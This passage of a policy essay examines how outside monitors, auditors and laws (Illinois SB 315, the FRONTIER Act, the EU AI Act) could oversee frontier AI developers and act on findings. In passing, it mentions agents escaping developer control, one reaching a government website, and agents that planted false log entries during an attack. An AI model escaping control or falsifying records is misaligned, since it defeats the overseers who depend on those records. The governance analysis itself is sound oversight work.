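More organisations would help, and Anthropic is in early discussions with several, including Hugging Face. But experts are scarce, and the developers' fear of leaks makes the shortage worse. If five developers each wanted six residents and none would share them, they would need 30 people who understand the most advanced models well enough to question the staff who built them. If METR's experts moved between companies, they could cover more of them, and they could notice when a practice that is routine at one company would be alarming at another. At Davis-Besse, a comparison between plants led to the discovery of a problem that the residents had missed.

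### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety employees before it announced its programme. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

The cause of the dismissals is in dispute. thezvi describes the ostensible reason as inappropriate sharing of information during an outside safety collaboration, and takes no position on whether the dismissals were justified. The three have since said that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. Korbak called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wants to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, wrote that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, given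 Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

The critics are former employees in a dispute with OpenAI, so they may have reasons to judge it harshly, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside. Their criticism of the terms matches what OpenAI and Apollo have published about approved contacts and limited scope.

Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage other staff from talking to assessors. An engineer who is unsure what counts as inappropriate sharing will find it safest to say nothing, and the rule on unapproved contacts adds to the risk of speaking. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing a list of what employees may not share and telling them they are free to discuss everything else, as Anthropic has done for METR's team.

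### What the embedded teams have reported

By late November 2026, neither METR's resident team at Anthropic nor any of OpenAI's four assessors had published findings, so nobody can yet say whether they detect more than a visiting reviewer would. Shorter embedded tests offer some encouragement. According to METR and CNA, tests lasting about three weeks each found weaknesses in both companies' internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

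METR spent eleven weeks studying automated research at Anthropic. This work was separate from the embedded programme, as Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote in a post on X reproduced by ETV Bharat, but it is the closest thing to a residency that has produced a public report. According to Infobae, METR changed its view of what might slow Anthropic's progress several times during those weeks and still had little confidence in its conclusion at the end. A reviewer who had left after two weeks might have published one of the views that METR later abandoned. Six weeks may therefore not be enough for Transluce, even though its subject is narrower.

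The same work also shows why evaluators need to interpret internal conversations carefully. In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR itself estimated that the company as a whole had sped up about twofold. An outsider who read the messages without examining the data behind them could have overstated the effect sixfold.

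## Laws and proposals: from a finding to a consequence

METR's team at Anthropic can publish its findings but can't make the company act on them, and OpenAI's assessors can't force OpenAI to act either. If one of them reported that a developer had skipped a promised test and the developer did nothing, any penalty would have to come from customers, investors or a government. Illinois and the European Union now have laws that could impose one. A bill in Congress would add a monitor with standing access and a quick way to halt a dangerous model.

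### The laws and where they stand

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first US state law to require outside audits of AI developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California and New York already required developers to publish safety plans, but the law firm Akerman points out that neither state has a clear way to check whether developers follow them. From January 2028, SB 315 will require a yearly audit of any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

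California has so far set rules for auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. It enacted two laws in September 2026. Under the first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to decide how it will designate expert auditors and when it will suspend them, for example for conflicts of interest or poor cybersecurity. The second creates a public register of auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may check the controls that state law requires. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules from the register or refer them to the attorney general.

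In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered subjects from cybersecurity to education, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk developed from the same framework, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte (2026). In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The policy writer Leicht argued in September that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law soon, because elections were approaching and a divided government was likely to follow.

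The European Commission has broader powers than Illinois. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, the Commission can examine the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

| | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
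|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audits start in 2028 | Bill, in committee in September 2026 | Law; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who inspects | An outside auditor | An outside auditor and, at the largest developers, a licensed verifier | The Commission or experts it appoints |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly for the auditor, continuously for the verifier | When the Commission sees a need |
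| Access | Whatever the audit reasonably requires, unredacted | For the verifier, unredacted records at any time | Documents on request, then the model itself |
| Who chooses the inspector | The developer, which also pays | The developer; the verifier needs a federal licence | The Commission |
| Who receives the findings | The developer first; the state and the public get a redacted copy | Federal and participating state officials and the public get a redacted audit report | The Commission |
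| Largest fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The White House Accord is voluntary, so breaking it carries no legal penalty in itself. But a company that falsely claimed to be managing its risks as promised might still violate an Illinois law, SB 315. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

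### What would happen to a skipped test in Illinois

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework to run a sabotage test before engineers use a new model, and a team skips the test the day after the yearly audit ends. SB 315 requires the developer to follow its own framework, so skipping the test also breaks the law, but the next audit may be a year away.

Under the law, the auditor should have access to all the material an audit reasonably needs, but the developer may ban note-taking and copying and insist that the auditor read everything on its premises. An auditor who has to compare 40 test dates with 40 deployment dates from memory will make mistakes. The auditor then has to judge whether the developer "substantially complied", and describe any material deviations and the reasons for them. Auditors might disagree about whether a single missed test is material.

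The report goes to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send it to the state's emergency-management agency and the attorney general. The state could therefore first hear of the skipped test 13 months after it happened, and even then it might not learn the details, because no state body has an explicit right to the full report (DLA Piper, 2026). The developer must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. The act exempts any full report in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests but doesn't specify how the state would get one.

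Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, found a similar gap in a plan for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) proposes filing a confidential, unredacted version with a regulator and naming someone to settle disputes over redactions. Illinois could adopt both measures without making any trade secrets public.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and a court can impose at most $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI was spending that much every two days in the autumn of 2026 to search its records for rogue agents. Even if detection is certain, P × F in the deterrence condition can't exceed $1 million for a first violation, so the fine alone would not deter a developer that expected to gain more than that by releasing a model a week early. Publication of the auditor's report may well hurt the developer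 more. The act also doesn't expressly empower anyone to suspend use of the model until the developer has run the test.

An employee could shorten the 13 months to a day. SB 315 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the state, to federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list outside auditors. An engineer who told a visiting auditor about the skipped test would need protection from some other law, and so would an engineer outside the safety staff, no matter whom they told. Extending SB 315's protection to reports made to auditors and embedded evaluators would cost developers nothing and would help both kinds of monitor.

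### What the FRONTIER Act would change

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two outside checks. Developers that earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much as in Illinois. Those that earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would assess the developer continuously and could see its unredacted records at any time. Its access would be close to a resident monitor's, though the bill does not require it to work in the developer's building.

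A verifier who checked the list of models in use against the tests on file every week would find the skipped test within seven days. The fine would grow daily until the breach ended, because the bill counts each day separately. A 30-day breach could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million in Illinois. A developer that discovered its own breach would therefore have a reason to end it quickly, whereas a flat fine is the same after 30 days as after one.

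The verifier's main task, though, is harder than the yearly auditor's, which is to check whether the developer followed its framework. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier judges whether a developer has reduced risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could disagree widely about that, especially if one expects the model to speed up medical research. An organisation that applies for a verifier's licence must also explain how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them. This addresses the last step of the detection chain, which the Illinois law leaves almost entirely to the developer.

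If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend or restrict the model's development, release or use inside the company. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding. The developer can ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order.

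The provisional order could solve the problem that delayed the shutdown at Davis-Besse, where the regulator wanted proof that was impossible to get while the plant was running. An AI developer could use the 45 days to run the tests the Secretary needed to see. But the threshold is high, and a skipped test would rarely amount to an imminent catastrophe, so most broken commitments would lead to a fine at the end of a lawsuit rather than a pause.

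The FRONTIER Act would also capture more incidents than Illinois's SB 315. Under SB 315, an agent that escapes its developer's control generally counts as a "critical safety incident" only if someone dies or is injured, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. Developers must report such incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI's 29-day delay might have been lawful in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act requires only a loss of control, so an agent that gets out of a training environment and into a government website would arguably qualify.

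Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the definition in the June discussion draft had already dropped the requirement of actual harm but left out models that deceive their developers. The July bill covers them. Their inclusion matters for monitors because the agents in the Hugging Face attack planted false entries in the records that investigators later had to rely on.

In exchange, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects, and Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. If Congress passed the Act before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin. Khan warns that under OpenAI's similar plan, state laws could disappear before their federal replacement works. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its licensing rules but can't guarantee that anyone qualified will apply.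 Congress could avoid a gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal one is operating.

### Penalties before and after harm

Developers disagree about whether an outside finding should be able to stop a release. OpenAI's June plan would require government testing before release, but Khan points out that the government could not block the model, and that the developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. Under those rules, a small, overworked testing office would provide almost no check. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block or reverse the deployment of models that fail, much as aviation regulators can with aircraft.

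The EU's powers are closer to Anthropic's proposal. For a developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million, several hundred times the maximum in Illinois. But the Commission needs a reason to investigate, and it has nobody on site who might provide one. The act also mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, and it is less clear how far it applies to a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

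Courts can also impose consequences, but usually after someone has suffered harm, so a skipped test that hurt nobody may never come before a judge. Under California's SB 813, if a person sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard recognised under the law is relevant but does not decide the case. That gives developers a reason to pay for an audit that nobody requires, but also to choose an auditor who will probably approve.

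### Three designs for closer oversight

None of these laws creates a full resident programme. Three proposals either come closer to one or explain how periodic audits could serve the same purpose.

Dedicated continuous supervision would apply the methods that regulators use at the largest banks to AI developers. A government agency would assign a permanent team to each leading developer. The team would read frequent reports, meet staff at every level and demand any other document it wanted. It would normally start by examining how the company manages risk, and investigate further when something looked odd, for example by repeating a safety test that gave a surprising result. Team members could do most of this from their own offices and visit the developer only to see its most sensitive material. They could also delay a model's release, require changes to the model or withdraw it.

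The case for this design is that the most serious dangers may arise unpredictably inside a company, months before a release. A company can't prepare for a supervisor who may ask about anything the way it can learn to satisfy a fixed questionnaire. But this freedom also lets the supervisor choose not to ask. Even supervisors with wide powers may act slowly, as those of Silicon Valley Bank did.

Leicht also wants a permanent presence, but one made up of private evaluators. A few of them would follow the company's Slack channels, read its logs, talk to executives and sit in the cafeteria. They could contact federal officials directly, and those officials could also send evaluators in to investigate serious incidents. Leicht argues for monitoring the company rather than each model, because decisions about how to set up a training run can create risks long before release.

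This design could start without a new law. The White House would tell developers that it expected them to admit the evaluators, and Leicht thinks the companies would comply to protect their planned share sales and their relations with the administration. Leicht concedes that governing by phone call is objectionable but defends it as the only quick option. The design is weakest at the step from a finding to a consequence. With no written rules to judge the response against, an official could ignore a serious finding, or act harshly on a minor one at a company that had annoyed the president.

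Brundage and colleagues rely on visiting auditors. The table lists their four levels of audit, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and what they recommend for each.

| Level | What the audit rests on | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Much of the evidence comes from the company on trust, and the findings mostly concern particular systems | Starting point for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, a view of the whole organisation | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
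| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still | Not yet feasible; needs research and trials |
| AAL-4 | Enough independent evidence to rule out major deception by the company | Not yet feasible; needs research and trials |

SB 315 does not set such a level. One auditor could interview 50 employees and search the raw computing records, another could read only the documents the company supplied, and both might satisfy the law. If Illinois required AAL-2, the second audit would not be enough.

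Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it expires. An auditor might conclude that monitoring is adequate "as long as agents cannot write to their own logs". Once software detects that they can, the finding lapses automatically and the company can no longer cite it. If a finding about OpenAI had depended on the shared software store being secure, it would have lapsed on 5 July 2026, and the company would have needed a new approval before it restarted its tests. Continuous verification of this kind works only for conditions that software can test, which excludes most questions about whether managers take safety seriously.

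The three designs are strong at different steps between detecting a breach and penalizing it. Leicht's residents would have a good chance of noticing a breach, but nothing would oblige anyone to act on their report. Audits at a stated level would make it clearer how much confidence a finding deserves, but the penalty would still depend on a law or a customer. Only dedicated supervision makes the same team responsible for noticing breaches and acting on them. This leaves fewer steps between the two, but it also means that a captured or timid team can block both.

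### Who should choose and employ the monitors

Leicht answers the objection about capture by arguing that evaluators could be more adversarial if the government required developers to admit them. Such a requirement would probably protect access for evaluators in general, but not necessarily for any particular evaluator. SB 315 bans financial interests between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result, yet a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to have a licence, but the developer would choose among the licence-holders. In the Gujarat experiment, researchers assigned the auditors, whereas both of these texts leave the choice to the developer.

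The bill does have an unusual safeguard: a verifier loses its licence if the models it has verified turn out to be inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles Tirole's suggestion of tying a supervisor's reward to an outcome everyone can see. However, a verifier could list every conceivable weakness to avoid blame, and the serious ones might get lost among them, as may have happened to some of the 31 open findings at Silicon Valley Bank. Ranking the findings and setting a deadline for each would reduce that risk.

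Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, so that a developer gains less by shopping around for an auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between the industry and its auditors. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, similar to the one that oversees company accountants in the United States. The FRONTIER Act would have the GAO, Congress's auditor, report each year on whether the verifiers were still independent of the industry. Such a report could reveal a decline in independence, but too late for the reviews already done that year.

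Another objection is that private organisations should not do a public job. Khan thinks a government assessment service could be quicker to set up and more independent than a new market of private assessors, because there are only about five leading developers. Leicht replies that the government lacks the experts, that departments are fighting over who controls AI policy, and that developers' staff already know and trust the private evaluators. He also thinks it is dangerous to put officials inside private companies, because the officials answer to politicians.

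Both have a point, and the work can be divided between private evaluators and the government. Private evaluators have the technical skill to find out whether a team ran a test, but ordering a company to stop using a model takes legal authority, which voters and courts should be able to control. A government that left the checking to private evaluators would still need enough experts of its own to recognize a weak report. Leicht accepts this, but notes that overseeing evaluators is easier than overseeing the training of a frontier model.

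### Skills, secrets and cost

Experts would be scarce under any of these designs. With teams as large as the Federal Reserve's at big banks, five developers would need 75 to 100 monitors. Cost would be a smaller problem. Assuming each monitor costs $1 million a year, 100 monitors would cost $100 million a year, or $20 million per developer, and the government could recover this through fees. SB 315 already requires large developers to pay their share of the state's costs of administering the act.

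However, even with more money, it takes time to train people with the right knowledge. Leicht describes METR as the closest thing to an evaluator that can do the whole job, but thinks it unwise for a government to depend on one organisation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia, and the FRONTIER Act would let a verifier subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for all of it. A biosecurity group could then test for biological dangers at every developer without learning about each company's cybersecurity. Dividing the work this way makes good use of scarce people, but someone still has to notice problems that fall between two specialties.

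Every additional monitor is another person who could leak a secret or lose a password. The usual response is to control how monitors see the material. Brundage and colleagues propose showing the most sensitive items to only a few members of an audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having AI tools summarise what nobody may read directly. Monitors would not need their own copy of a model's weights. These rules would help less under Whole-Lab Inspection, where the monitor's own government might want the secrets. With domestic monitors, they seem adequate for most records, provided that restrictions on notes and copies do not make the audit impossible. An auditor could, for example, take proper notes on a company-owned computer in a locked room and leave them there.

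Khan objects that audits would be costly for smaller firms, since a start-up would have to pay for them just as it tries to join the leading developers. The thresholds in the American laws and proposals largely address this concern. If a thorough audit took 19,000 hours, as the Portuguese bank inspections did for each banking group, and cost an assumed $300 an hour, the bill would be $5.7 million, or about 1.1% of yearly revenue for a company at the Illinois threshold.

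But the revenue thresholds could also exempt companies that build dangerous models. A start-up could spend $5 billion of its investors' money on a highly capable model while earning only $10 million. It would be exempt from the audits in both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, because both require a minimum revenue. Its model could be as dangerous as any other, and when a company has not yet begun to sell, the risks arise inside the company. Computing power and development spending would be better triggers than revenue, with public money to help firms that could not afford the audits.

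### Residents and visitors in one system

Several of these proposals already combine standing monitors with separate checks at intervals or after incidents.

| Design | What the standing part checks | What the periodic part checks |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Whether policies, monitoring and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough | Whether the developer followed its published framework in the past year |
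| Leicht | Daily safety practices, logs and decisions about training | What went wrong in a serious incident |
| Dedicated supervision | Frequent reports, meetings and signs of trouble | One subject in depth, sometimes at several developers at once |
| Brundage and colleagues | Fast-changing systems, mainly by software | Governance and safety culture, plus major releases and incidents |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the auditor judges whether the developer kept its commitments. The summary from Trahan's office does not specify whether one organisation may do both. If it may, the audit loses much of its value, since an auditor would be unlikely to report a breach that colleagues had overlooked all year.

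Dividing the work by how long the evidence lasts would suit safety commitments better. A resident, or a verifier with access at any time, could concentrate on lapses that leave few records, such as an unmonitored training run, a model used before it is approved, or an incident report filed without telling the victims. A yearly auditor could compare the dates of tests with the dates of releases, sample the access controls that protect model weights, and confirm that the company followed its own rules when it amended its policy.

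The auditor could also recheck a random sample of the matters the resident had cleared. The auditor and the resident should come from different organisations, and the developer should choose neither, to keep them from failing together. The visiting auditors would handle comparisons between developers.

Both would need a way to get a decision. The 72-hour referral in the FRONTIER Act could be used for the most serious findings, and a slower version for ordinary breaches. A monitor would report a skipped test to the developer and the regulator on the same day. The developer would have, say, ten days to run the test or take the model out of use. If it did neither, a daily fine would begin. The regulator could grant more time, but only with written reasons that the next auditor would read.
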